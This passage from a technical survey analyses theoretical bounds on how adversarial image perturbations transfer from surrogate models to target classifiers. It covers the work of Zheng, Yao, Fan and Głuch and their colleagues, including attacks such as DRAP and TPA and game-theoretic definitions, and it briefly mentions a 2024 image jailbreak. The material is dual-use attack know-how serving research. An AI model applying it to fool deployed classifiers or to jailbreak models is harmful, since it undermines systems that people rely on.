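| The model's parameters | The numbers in the altered image |
| Errors on the training examples | Surrogates that the attack fails to fool |
| New examples | Target models |
| Overfitting: the model does well only on its training examples | The attack works only on its surrogates |

Researchers have used the analogy to invent attacks. People who train image classifiers often resize or shift the training images at random so that the classifier doesn't depend on exact positions, and the DI attack does much the same to the altered image before each step. The analogy also fits the 2024 image jailbreak that worked only on the eight models it was built on, as an overfitted attack would.

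### When the target is an independent draw

The analogy works best when the surrogates and the target come from the same source, as in Katzir and Elovici's experiments, where the networks differed only in their random starting weights. Suppose an attacker finishes an attack, then trains 100 new networks in the same way and finds that the attack fools 95 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, the attacker can be 95% confident that the attack fools at least

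$$0.95-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 100}}\approx 0.83$$

of all the networks that this training procedure would produce. This is a useful rate guarantee, and it needs no theory of why attacks transfer.

The bound requires the test networks to be independent draws from the same source as the target, a condition that real surrogates and targets rarely meet. Most public image networks were trained on the same photographs, so the surrogates are not independent of each other. The target may also have a different architecture or a defence, and researchers have not agreed on a population of targets to draw it from. Two theories from 2025 each relax one part of the assumption. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows the targets to come from a different distribution. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable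 Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows the surrogates to depend on each other.

### A bound for targets from another distribution

Zheng and colleagues describe a model by its parameters $w$. The surrogates come from a distribution $P_S$ and the targets from a distribution $P_T$. For an altered image $x'$, the loss $\ell(x',w)$ measures how badly the attack fails on model $w$. In the simplest version it is 0 if the attack fools the model and 1 if it does not. The risk is the average loss over a distribution:

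$$R_S(x')=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_S}[\ell(x',w)],\qquad R_T(x')=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_T}[\ell(x',w)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, $R_S$ is the share of surrogates that withstand the attack and $R_T$ is the share of targets that do. The transferability gap is $R_T(x')-R_S(x')$, the extra failure on the targets. Their Theorem 2 limits this gap for any attack within the perturbation budget whose surrogate risk is at most $r$:

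$$R_T(x')-R_S(x')\;\le\;\frac{1}{c_1}\,D+c_2\,r .$$

$D$ is the "adversarial model discrepancy", which compares the two distributions only by how their models respond to attacks that already do well on the surrogates:

$$D=\sup_{x'',\,t}\big\{t\,R_T(x'')-\Lambda(x'',t)\big\},\qquad \Lambda(x'',t)=\inf_{\alpha}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_S}[\phi^*(t\,\ell(x'',w)+\alpha)]-\alpha\big\}.$$

Here $x''$ ranges over all attacks within the budget whose surrogate risk is at most $r$. The number $t$ rescales the loss and $\alpha$ shifts it. The convex function $\phi$ sets how to measure the difference between two distributions, and $\phi^*(u)=\sup_v\{uv-\phi(v)\}$ is its conjugate. The constants $c_1>0$ and $c_2\ge0$ must satisfy

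$$\Lambda(x',c_1)-c_1R_S(x')\;\le\; c_1c_2R_S(x').$$

The proof is short. Because $D$ is a supremum, it is at least as large as the expression in its braces when $x''=x'$ and $t=c_1$. Together with the condition on the constants, this gives

$$D\;\ge\; c_1R_T(x')-\Lambda(x',c_1)\;\ge\; c_1\big(R_T(x')-R_S(x')\big)-c_1c_2R_S(x').$$

Dividing by $c_1$ and using $R_S(x')\le r$ gives the theorem. Adding $R_S(x')$ to both sides then bounds the risk over the targets:

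$$R_T(x')\;\le\; R_S(x')+\frac{1}{c_1}D+c_2r .$$

The simplest version of Zheng and colleagues' result uses total variation distance, for which $c_1$ can be 1 and $c_2$ can be 0. The discrepancy is then the largest difference between $R_T$ and $R_S$ over all the attacks that $x''$ can be. Since $x'$ is one of those attacks, the theorem reduces to the fact that the gap for $x'$ is no larger than the largest gap. This is true of any two distributions, and it doesn't explain why the largest gap should be small.

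### A worked case with total variation distance

The bound has more content if $D$ is replaced by the ordinary total variation distance between the two distributions, which is never smaller. This distance does not depend on any attack. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of models:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sup_A\big|P_T(A)-P_S(A)\big| .$$

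Let $A$ be the set of models that an attack fools. If the attack fools 95% of surrogates and the distance is 0.5, then

$$P_T(A)\;\ge\; P_S(A)-\mathrm{TV}=0.95-0.5=0.45,$$

so the attack fools at least 45% of targets. A distance of 0.5 could arise if half the targets came from the surrogates' distribution and the other half had an architecture that no surrogate has. The attack would then fool 95% of the first half, which is 47.5% of all targets, even if it failed on every target in the second half. The bound of 45% is close to this.

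Usually, though, an attacker wants to defeat one particular model, so $P_T$ puts all its probability on that model. If the surrogates come from a continuous distribution, the chance of drawing exactly the target's parameters is zero. If $A$ contains only the target, then $P_T(A)=1$ and $P_S(A)=0$, so the distance is 1, its maximum. The bound then guarantees only that the attack fools at least −5% of targets, which is vacuous. The same is true for any finite list of deployed models.

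Part of the problem is that total variation distance counts two networks as different if their parameters differ at all, even if they give the same answers. The discrepancy $D$ avoids this because it compares only how well attacks work. But the bound is still weak for a single target and a 0-or-1 loss, because $R_T$ is then either 0 or 1. If the target withstands an attack that fools 96% of surrogates, $D$ is at least $1-0.04=0.96$, and the bound for an attack that fools 95% of surrogates is at least $0.05+0.96$, which is above 1. The bound can rule out failure only for an attack that fools a larger share of surrogates than every attack the target withstands, and checking this condition requires already knowing which attacks the target withstands.

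### What it costs to have only a few surrogates

An attacker can't compute $R_S$ exactly either, because it is an average over all the surrogates that $P_S$ could produce. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a PAC-Bayes bound, a tool from learning theory that limits how far performance on a sample can differ from performance on its source. Write $\hat R_S$ for the average loss on the $K$ surrogates that the attacker actually has. With high probability,

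$$R_T(x')\;\le\;\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+e)+\frac{1}{c_1}D+c_2r+\text{sampling term}.$$

The first term is the attack's worst result on the surrogates when someone moves the altered image by up to a distance $\rho$. It is low if the attack sits in a flat region, where small changes don't spoil it. For an image of $d$ numbers and a budget $\epsilon$, the sampling term is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(1+\epsilon^2/\rho^2)}{4(K-1)}} .$$

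Zheng and colleagues' main experiment used $K=200$ surrogates and images of 299 by 299 pixels, so $d=268{,}203$. The following calculation assumes that $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ are in the same norm, as the ratio seems to require. If $\rho$ is no larger than $\epsilon$, the sampling term is above 15, although the risk cannot exceed 1. If $\rho$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the neighbourhood contains the original photograph, which most of the surrogates presumably classify correctly, so the first term is close to 1. The bound is therefore vacuous or nearly so for any $\rho$, even if the targets come from the same distribution as the surrogates. With $\rho=\epsilon$, bringing the sampling term down to 1 would take more than 46,000 surrogates.

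The theorem also requires the 200 surrogates to be independent draws from $P_S$. They were snapshots of five networks, saved after each of 40 passes through the training data, so consecutive snapshots of the same network were probably very similar.

### The attack drawn from the bound

Zheng and colleagues used the bound to design an attack called DRAP. Because of the discrepancy term, they wanted surrogates with different weaknesses, so they chose three ordinary and two adversarially trained networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. Because of the flatness term, they looked for attacks that survive small changes. For each snapshot in turn, DRAP finds a small change to the altered image that weakens the attack on that snapshot, then adjusts the attack to work despite the change.

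The tests of DRAP used 1,000 photographs and 31 target models. For untargeted attacks with a max-norm limit of 4/255, DRAP succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. The best earlier method, SIA, which transforms different parts of the image at random, succeeded 45.1% of the time. For targeted attacks with a limit of 16/255, the figures were 43.5% and 29.4%.

DRAP's untargeted lead of 1.1 points over SIA came entirely from targets with defences. SIA did better against undefended convolutional networks (82.9% against 80.3%) and against undefended transformers and related models (49.2% against 42.6%). A different mix of targets could therefore have reversed the order. The comparison is also uneven, because DRAP used 200 snapshots while the earlier methods used only the five original networks.

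Removing the search for flatness lowered DRAP's untargeted success rate from 46.1% to 43.6%, which suggests that flatness helps only a little. The basic attack, which repeats the sign method on the five original networks, succeeded 22.2% of the time. Most of DRAP's gain over it therefore came from other changes, such as the extra snapshots and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

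### A bound for surrogates that depend on each other

Yao and colleagues study attacks that use several surrogates at once, and assume that surrogates and targets come from the same distribution over parameters. (They also discuss how to extend the theory to different distributions.) Their loss $J$ measures how wrong a model is, so the attacker wants it to be high. Write $L(x')$ for the average loss over all models in the distribution, $\hat L(x')$ for the average over the $N$ surrogates, and $x^*$ for the best possible attack within the budget, the one that maximises $L$. They define the transferability error as

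$$\mathrm{TE}(x')=L(x^*)-L(x') .$$

The transferability error measures how far an attack falls short of the best one, not how well it transfers. If every model in the distribution resists every perturbation within the budget, even the best attack fools none of them, yet its transferability error is zero. A proof that the error is small therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will fool any model.

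The link with learning theory comes from splitting the error into three parts:

$$\mathrm{TE}(x')=\big[L(x^*)-\hat L(x^*)\big]+\big[\hat L(x^*)-\hat L(x')\big]+\big[\hat L(x')-L(x')\big].$$

The attacker chose $x'$ to maximise the loss on the surrogates, so the middle part is zero or negative. The error is therefore at most twice the largest difference between $L$ and $\hat L$ over all inputs. Learning theorists use the same argument to compare a model's training error with its error on new data.

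**Vulnerability and diversity.** Yao and colleagues also split the average loss itself. Suppose the correct label $y$ is 1 or −1, each model gives a score $f(x')$, and the loss is $(f(x')-y)^2$. If $\bar f$ is the average score over all models, then

$$\mathrm{TE}(x')=L(x^*)-\underbrace{(\bar f(x')-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\,f(x')}_{\text{diversity}} .$$

From this they conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. But the formula measures variance over the whole population of models, which the attacker doesn't choose. More variance also need not mean more transfer. Suppose the correct label is 1 and every model gives the altered image a score of −0.5. All of them are wrong, with vulnerability 2.25 and diversity zero. Now suppose half the models give a score of 1 and the other half −2. The average score is still −0.5, but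 diversity rises to 2.25, so the total loss doubles to 4.5 and the transferability error falls. Yet the attack now fools only half the models.

**Complexity.** To limit the difference between $L$ and $\hat L$, Yao and colleagues adapt Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of functions can fit random noise. Give each surrogate $i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1, and define

$$\mathcal R_N=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{x,y}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,J(\theta_i,x,y)\Big].$$

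This is high if, for most random splits of the surrogates into two groups, some input causes a high loss in one group and a low loss in the other. An attacker could then easily fit the peculiarities of the surrogates. For fully connected networks with $l$ layers, they prove that

$$\mathcal R_N\le\frac{(\sqrt{2l\ln2}+1)\,BT}{\sqrt N},$$

where $B$ is the largest size of an input and $T$ multiplies together, for each layer, the largest weight norm among the surrogates. More surrogates and smaller weights both lower this limit.

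Their final theorem limits the transferability error to $4\mathcal R_N$ plus a second term, with probability at least $1-p$. If the loss never exceeds $\beta$, the second term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H^{1/\alpha}}{p}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1},\quad\alpha>1 .$$

$\alpha$ is a free parameter. $H$, a Hellinger integral, measures how strongly the surrogates depend on each other. It is 1 if they are independent and grows with their dependence, so the bound is tighter when the surrogates are less dependent.

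This bound is also uninformative when there are few surrogates. The transferability error can never exceed $\beta$, but with 18 surrogates the second term alone is above $2.2\beta$ at 95% confidence, even if the surrogates are independent and $\alpha$ is chosen as favourably as possible. It takes at least 92 surrogates to bring that term below $\beta$, before the complexity term is added.

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three image collections, combining six architectures with three ways of transforming the training images and three penalties on large weights. They attacked up to 18 networks at a time and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-18. Success and vulnerability both rose as they took more attack steps or added more surrogates. Diversity sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but it was only about a tenth of the loss in the first set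 of tests and about a hundredth of the vulnerability in some of the CIFAR-10 tests. The experiments therefore give little support to the advice about diversity, at least when diversity is measured as variance. The ResNet-18 also had a different architecture from every surrogate, so the theorem's assumption of a shared distribution didn't hold.

### Flat peaks

An attack that climbs a narrow peak in the surrogate's loss can miss the corresponding peak in the target's loss if the two are slightly misaligned. Broad peaks are more likely to overlap. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both report experiments in which flatness improves transfer, and both acknowledge that the theory behind this is missing or underdeveloped.

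Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, tried to supply it. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the target's loss at $x$ minus the surrogate's loss $J_S(x)$. For small perturbations $\delta$, their theorem limits the average of $\Delta(x+\delta)^2$ over images to the average of the sum of these three parts:

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Difference between the models at the original image | $\Delta(x)^2+C\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla\Delta(x)\rVert^2$ |
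| Slope of the surrogate's loss at the altered image | $(1+C)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla J_S(x+\delta)\rVert^2$ |
| Curvature of the surrogate's loss at the altered image | $2\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i\lvert\partial^2J_S(x+\delta)/\partial x_i^2\rvert$ |

$C$ is at most 1 and depends on the data. Fan and colleagues treat flatness as a small slope, and conclude that it does not guarantee better transfer because the curvature may still be large. Zheng and colleagues agree that flatness helps but is not enough. The two papers appear to differ partly because they define flatness differently. The tip of a needle-shaped peak is flat for Fan and colleagues because its slope is zero, but not for Zheng and colleagues, who look at how much the attack worsens anywhere in a small neighbourhood.

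A certificate for the target supports the same conclusion without either bound, because it rules out every attack within the budget, no matter how flat the surrogate's peak is.

The theorem is also restricted to small perturbations. The bound depends on the target only through its behaviour at the original image, but two models can have the same loss and slope there and still give different answers for the altered image. The bound can hold only for perturbations too small for this to happen, and Fan and colleagues don't specify how small that is.

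They then claim that the target's squared loss is at least $|J_S(x+\delta)^2-K|$, where $K$ is the sum of the three parts, but this does not follow. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10 and the target's is 5. The squared difference between them is 25, so $K$ can be 25, and the claim would put the target's squared loss at 75 or more when it is 25. If the squared difference for a single image is at most $K$, the target's loss on that image is at least $J_S(x+\delta)-\sqrt{K}$, which is $10-\sqrt{25}=5$ in this example.

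Fan and colleagues also designed an attack, TPA, which lowers the slope at random points around the altered image and so limits the curvature too. With a max-norm limit of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate, it succeeded against two transformers 93.5% and 91.0% of the time, at least 35 points more often than DI or a basic momentum attack. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 4/255 and five surrogates, TPA succeeded only 20.1% of the time against undefended transformers and related models, compared with 27.1% for DI and 23.2% for the momentum attack. The smaller limit may explain part of the reversal, but an advantage that depends so heavily on the setting is weak evidence for the theorem behind TPA.

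### Can a bound guide attacks without certifying them?

None of these three papers appears to compute its full bound for a real attack on real networks. One obstacle for Zheng and colleagues is that an attacker needs the target models to measure the discrepancy, just as with gradient alignment. They call the terms for the transferability gap "intractable" when the target models are unavailable.

They reply that the terms still help an attacker choose surrogates. This is partly reasonable, since an engineer can learn from a formula which quantities to reduce without being able to calculate the result, and DRAP is a working attack. But lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it limits. If the bound on a failure rate falls from 16 to 15, the failure rate may not have changed, so the evidence for the advice has to come from experiments. Experimental success is hard to credit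 to the theorems, because attackers were already combining varied surrogates and looking for flat peaks before anyone had proved these bounds. RAP, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers as DRAP, was designed to look for flat peaks because of an intuition.

Researchers could test the guidance more directly, because they have the target models in an experiment. They could estimate the discrepancy for many sets of surrogates and check whether the sets with lower values produce better attacks. The total variation version would correlate with attack success partly by construction, because it is itself a difference in how well attacks work. A fairer test would use a measure that doesn't involve attacks, such as how often the surrogates and targets disagree on ordinary photographs.

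## A definition that requires the attack to beat every bounded defender

Bounds on an attack's success against unseen models need a distribution of targets, and researchers have not agreed on one. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by not averaging over targets. Under its definition, an attack is transferable only if the same attack defeats every defender whose computation stays within a stated limit.

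### The game

The learning task is chosen at random. It consists of a source of inputs and a rule that gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The attacker draws labelled examples from the task and sends the defender a batch of $q$ inputs. The defender can also draw labelled examples, and must answer every input in the batch. The attacker never sees the defender's model, which the defender can build after the batch arrives.

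Circuit size limits what each player can compute. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and its size is the number of gates. Every program that runs for a limited time on inputs of a fixed length has an equivalent circuit, so a limit on size covers everything a player does, including reading examples and training a model.

Write $S_A$ for the attacker's size, $S_B$ for the largest size allowed to a defender, and $\mathbf y$ for the defender's answers to the batch $\mathbf x$. Here $\epsilon$ is an error rate, such as 1%, and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget. By the formal definition in the paper's appendix, the attack is transferable if two conditions hold for every circuit $B$ of size at most $S_B$:

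$$P\big[\mathrm{err}(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)>2\epsilon\big]\ge c,\qquad \Big|P\big[B(\mathbf x')=0\big]-P\big[B(\mathbf x)=0\big]\Big|\le\frac s2 .$$

The first condition, transferability, requires the defender to get more than a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the batch wrong with probability at least $c$. The second, undetectability, requires that no circuit within the limit respond very differently to the attacker's batch than to an ordinary batch $\mathbf x'$. This property is called computational indistinguishability, and two sources of data can have it even if they are very different. For example, an encrypted "yes" is never the same as an encrypted "no", but telling them apart requires the key or an impractical amount of computing.

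(The informal definition in the body of the paper applies the first condition to defenders of size $S_A$ instead of $S_B$. It also requires $S_B$ to be large enough to learn the task to error $\epsilon$. The appendix leaves this out, so an attack can qualify merely because its opponents are too small to learn anything.)

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, points out that an attacker can usually meet the first condition alone by sending strange inputs that no small circuit can label. The attacker can always meet the second alone by passing on ordinary data, so the difficulty is meeting both at once.

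### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

The main theorem of Głuch and colleagues is that every learnable task in their setting has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack.

A watermark lets the owner of a model recognise copies. The owner trains an accurate model with a hidden flaw and keeps a secret batch of inputs that trigger it. Someone who copies the model will get too many of these inputs wrong and cannot tell that they are a test, while someone who trained a model from scratch can answer them correctly. In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes an accurate model $f$, and the attacker studies it before sending a batch of inputs. Either $f$ gets at most a fraction $7\epsilon$ of the batch wrong or the defender flags the batch. The defender must also leave most ordinary batches unflagged.

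The formal theorem covers tasks that circuits of size about $T=\sqrt S/\log S$ can learn, for any chosen size $S$.

| Outcome | Size of the player who must succeed | Size of the opponents | Probabilities in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | $S$ | Below the order of $T$ | The owner's model is accurate at least 10/24 of the time; a model trained from scratch passes at least 21/24 of the time, and a copy at most 19/24 |
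| Defence | Order of $S$ | Below the order of $T$ | An ordinary batch goes unflagged at least 13/24 of the time; a harmful one slips through at most 11/24 |
| Transferable attack | $S$ | Up to $S$ | The defender's error exceeds $2\epsilon$ at least 3/24 of the time; responses to the two kinds of batch differ by at most 19/48 |

The proof sets up a zero-sum game between circuits of size about $T$. The attacker's circuit produces a model and a batch. The defender's circuit sees both, answers the batch and may raise an alarm. Half of the defender's score comes from the attacker's batch, where either low error or an alarm counts as success. The other half comes from an ordinary batch, where success requires low error and no alarm. The defender succeeds automatically if the attacker's model is inaccurate.

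If both players may choose their circuits at random, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the game a value $v$. The attacker has a mix of circuits that holds every defender to an average score of at most $v$, and the defender has a mix that scores at least $v$ against every attacker. The rest of the proof depends on $v$:

1. If $v$ is at least 19/24, the defender's mix becomes a defence. The defender trains $f$ and flags a batch if the mix raises an alarm or disagrees with $f$ on more than $3\epsilon$ of the inputs. If $f$ gets more than $7\epsilon$ wrong and no flag goes up, the mix itself must have got more than $4\epsilon$ wrong. An attacker who could achieve this often would have held the defender's mix below $v$.
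2. If $v$ is lower, the attacker's mix produces a batch that small defenders cannot answer or detect reliably, even with the model in hand. If some circuit of size $S$ can answer the batch without using that model, the result is a watermark.
3. If no circuit of size $S$ can, the batch is a transferable attack.

The square root comes from the number of gates needed to run a mix of circuits. There are at most $2^{3T\log T}$ circuits of size $T$, and by a theorem of Lipton and Young, a nearly optimal mix needs only about as many circuits as the logarithm of that number. The mix therefore has roughly $T\log T$ circuits with $T$ gates each, or about $S$ gates in all.

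### What the constants allow

The definition requires $s$ to be smaller than $c$, but the theorem has $s=19/24$ and $c=3/24$. With these values, an attack can qualify without being hard to detect. Suppose an attacker sends ordinary data 61% of the time and obvious nonsense with unguessable labels the other 39%. Any circuit's response to this mixture differs from its response to ordinary data by at most 39 percentage points, just under the limit of 19/48 (about 39.6%). Every defender makes too many errors 39% of the time, well above the required 12.5%.

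The guaranteed defence is weak too. A defender who flags 11/24 of all batches at random meets the condition on ordinary data and lets through at most 13/24 of harmful batches, compared with the limit of 11/24. The theorem also states undetectability against circuits of size $S$, but the proof appears to establish it only for size about $T$.

At each input length $n$, at least one of the three outcomes exists, but which one may vary with $n$. Głuch and colleagues conclude that one outcome exists "with frequency 1/3", meaning that its share of the lengths up to $n$ eventually stays at about a third or more. This does not follow, because if the outcomes took turns in blocks, each a hundred times as long as all the earlier blocks together, every outcome's share would repeatedly drop to 1% or less. The claim that at least one outcome exists at each length does not depend on this step.

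### Hiding a point near the boundary

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues start with points evenly spaced around a circle. A secret line through the centre divides them into two classes. A learner who has seen $K$ labelled points can place the line with an error of order $1/K$, because the nearest labelled points on either side of it are about that far apart. No learner has more than a 3% chance of getting the error below $1/(2K)$.

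They then encrypt half of the examples, both points and labels, with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A learner without the secret key can therefore find the line from the plain examples, apply it to an encrypted point and return an encrypted answer.

The attacker draws $900/\epsilon$ examples and fits a line to the plain ones. The attacker then picks random points very close to that line, encrypts them and mixes them with ordinary plain points, so that about half of the batch is encrypted, as usual. Because the points near the line are encrypted, the defender cannot see that they crowd around it. The attack also needs the plain examples, because the attacker uses them to find the line.

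The defender has too few gates to read more than about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, and so can learn the line only to an error of about $10\epsilon^2$. Those errors lie close to the line. The attacker's points come from a region that covers a share of about $\epsilon$ of the circle, so the defender gets about $10\epsilon^2/\epsilon=10\epsilon$ of them wrong. Since only half of the batch is encrypted, the error on the whole batch is about

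$$\frac12\times\frac{10\epsilon^2}{\epsilon}=5\epsilon>2\epsilon .$$

The formal theorem allows the attacker $10^3/\epsilon^{1.3}$ gates and the defender $1/(100\epsilon^2)$. The attacker is smaller than the defender, as the paper claims, only if $\epsilon$ is below about $7\times10^{-8}$. At larger values of $\epsilon$, the defender has fewer gates than the paper's method needs to learn the task. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the attacker has about 25 trillion gates, the defender has 100 trillion, and the batch contains 1.6 billion inputs. The attack succeeds if the defender gets more than 32 of them wrong, and by the estimate above it gets about 80 wrong. "High error" in this definition can therefore mean five mistakes in a hundred million inputs, while successful attacks on image classifiers often cause errors on most of the images.

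The main theorem also doesn't cover this example, as Głuch and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem covers only tasks with one correct label per input, but encryption is random, so each encrypted point has many correct answers.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss found a simpler example in which each input has one correct label and which needs only ordinary public-key encryption. Each natural input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a learner only has to copy the visible one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another, independent one. A defender without the secret key can neither notice the change nor do noticeably better than guessing, so its error rate is about 50%.

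They can also modify any task so that it has a transferable attack. They attach an encrypted 0 to every natural input and change the labelling rule so that an encrypted 1 reverses the label. In a version for photographs, the correct label for a panda with an encrypted 1 attached would be "gibbon". The attacker attaches encrypted random bits without changing the photographs.

### What a transferable attack implies

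By a converse theorem of Głuch and colleagues, every transferable attack yields something close to a basic tool of cryptography, provided that $S_A\le S_B$ and circuits of size $S_A$ can learn the task. The tool is an EFID pair, which is two sources of data that are efficient to sample, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable. In this case, the sources are the ordinary batches and the attacker's batches. They are far apart because someone who knew the correct labels could train a model, have it answer a batch and check whether its error exceeded $2\epsilon$. If the training succeeds with probability $p$, the distance between the sources, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

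$$\tfrac12\big(p+c-1-e^{-\epsilon q/3}\big).$$

For the encrypted circle, $p$ and $c$ are both 0.9 and $\epsilon q$ is 16, so the distance is at least 0.40, but a defender can detect only a negligible difference.

Standard EFID pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do, and pseudorandom generators are enough to build encryption. Głuch and colleagues caution that their pairs may not yield a generator, because sampling them requires examples from the task. The converse is also weak at the main theorem's constants. Even with $p=1$ and a very large batch, it guarantees a distance of only 1/16, while the definition allows a detectable difference of up to 19/48. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time meet both conditions without any cryptography.

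Another theorem rules out transferable attacks on simple tasks. The VC dimension of a class of labelling rules is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Lines through the centre of a circle can label two points in all four ways but no three in all eight, so their VC dimension is 2. Głuch and colleagues prove that a defence against attackers of any size exists if the correct rule comes from a class of bounded VC dimension. The plain circle task therefore has a defence, and only the encrypted version has a transferable attack.

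The defender uses an algorithm from 2020 that may abstain on inputs. With high probability, it abstains on at most $\epsilon/2$ of an ordinary batch and gets at most $\epsilon/2$ of any batch wrong, whoever sent it. The defender flags a batch if the algorithm abstains on more than $2\epsilon/3$ of it. The model's error on an unflagged batch is then at most $2\epsilon/3+\epsilon/2\approx1.17\epsilon$, which is below $2\epsilon$.

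The defence needs about $d\log^2 d/\epsilon^3$ training examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\epsilon$ is the error rate. With $d$ equal to a million and an error rate of 1%, that is at least 190 trillion examples. The proof also assumes that a small circuit can find a rule in the class that fits given data. In the public-key example, if the keys come from $\lambda$ random bits, there are at most $2^\lambda$ labelling rules, so the VC dimension is at most $\lambda$. The task still has a transferable attack, because finding the right rule would amount to breaking the encryption. A small VC dimension therefore rules out transferable attacks only when fitting the data is computationally easy.

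### Two outcomes and a task with neither

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that the watermark option is unnecessary for classification tasks. If circuits of size $\sqrt S/(4\log S)$ can learn the task, then either an attacker or a defender of size about $S$ can beat all opponents of size below the order of $\sqrt S$.

The new theorem also has better constants. By the paper's calculation, the earlier theorem can guarantee an attack that causes an average error of 21%, but a detector might flag its inputs at a rate up to 58 points away from the normal rate. Sending nonsense 58% of the time would cause an error of about 29%. The new theorem guarantees the same 21% with a difference of at most 2 points, and sending nonsense could not cause that much error within that limit. If no such attack exists, the theorem guarantees only a modest defence, in which either the model gets at most 54% of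 the attacker's inputs wrong or the flag rates differ by at least 0.1 points.

One constructed task with many correct answers has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the size advantage is a little less than quadratic. Each input marks a stage of a long computation that nobody can shorten by working on several parts at once. A correct answer to an input at stage $\ell$ must be at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further along. Encryption hides the stage from the model, and an attacker can defeat any published model by feeding the model's answers back to it until it reaches a stage it cannot get past. But a defender who keeps computing after the input arrives can carry out the extra steps, so no single attack defeats every defender. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and it is still unknown whether a larger advantage would guarantee that such tasks have either a transferable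 attack or a defence.

Głuch and colleagues offer defenders a rule of thumb based on the quadratic gap. If an attacker can perform $T$ operations, $T^2$ are enough for a defence whenever one exists. A defender who fails with $T^2$ operations therefore has evidence for a transferable attack. But an attacker with one graphics processor can do $10^{15}$ operations in about a minute, while the defender's $10^{30}$ would take a supercomputer that does $10^{18}$ a second more than 30,000 years. The theorem also proves only that a suitable circuit exists. A defender who fails to find it may have searched badly, since the number of possible circuits grows exponentially with their size.

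### What the definition gains and gives up

This definition offers an attacker more than the other theorems do. Someone who knows only the task and a limit on the defender's computing can be confident, before attacking the encrypted circle, that the attack will work, whatever the target's architecture, training method or parameters. The definition also settles the correct answer to any altered input, because the labelling rule covers every possible input.

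The definition no longer describes what most researchers mean by transfer, though, because it involves no surrogate. Głuch and colleagues call it "slightly nonstandard" for this reason and suggest imagining that the attacker first trains a model and then attacks it. The definition also has no perturbation budget, so the attacker need not start from a real photograph or keep its meaning. It requires undetectability instead, which is a different restriction because a perturbation too small for a person to see may leave a statistical pattern that a program can find.

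Nobody has shown that ordinary image attacks satisfy the definition. Some clearly do not if the size limit allows defended networks like the two that withstood the baseline attack in the 2022 benchmark, because an attack that fails against even one allowed defender is disqualified, however many other models it defeats.

Tramèr and colleagues hypothesized that attacks transfer between accurate but vulnerable models. In reply, Głuch and colleagues argue that whether this holds depends on the computing resources of the attacker and the defender. Their theorems support this for universal attacks. But computing resources do not explain why attacks fail to transfer on the digits with two altered pixels, where a faster computer would not help an attacker who has only the linear model.

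They also speculate that if more capable models share more weaknesses, it may be because those models solve computationally harder problems. The converse theorem does not support this for ordinary attacks. Attacks transfer readily between linear digit classifiers, which have a low VC dimension and are easy to train.

### Games between real classifiers

Other game-theoretic models keep the perturbation budget and limit the defender to a particular set of classifiers. Suppose a defender can choose between two classifiers, and an attacker has one perturbation that defeats only the first and another that defeats only the second. If the attacker always uses the same perturbation, the defender can choose the classifier it doesn't defeat. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose the perturbation, the attack succeeds half the time whichever classifier the defender picks. *Robust Attacks against Multiple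 Classifiers* (2019) treats the best attack on a finite set of classifiers as a random mix of this kind, computed separately for each image. It also warns that attacking the average of the classifiers has no comparable guarantee.

In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and Berard (2020) extend the idea to whole classes of classifiers, such as all networks with one architecture. They train an attack generator against a classifier that adapts to the generator, and prove that the game has an equilibrium whose generator can attack any classifier in the class. In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) prove a minimax theorem for perturbations within a fixed distance, and write that the theorem helps explain transfer. A minimax theorem does provide one attack that works to some extent against every classifier in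 the game, but how well it works depends on the game's value, which may be low.

A game can also have an equilibrium in which both sides' best choices are simple. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, assume that the decision boundary is locally linear. They prove that the fast gradient method and randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input, are then best responses to each other.

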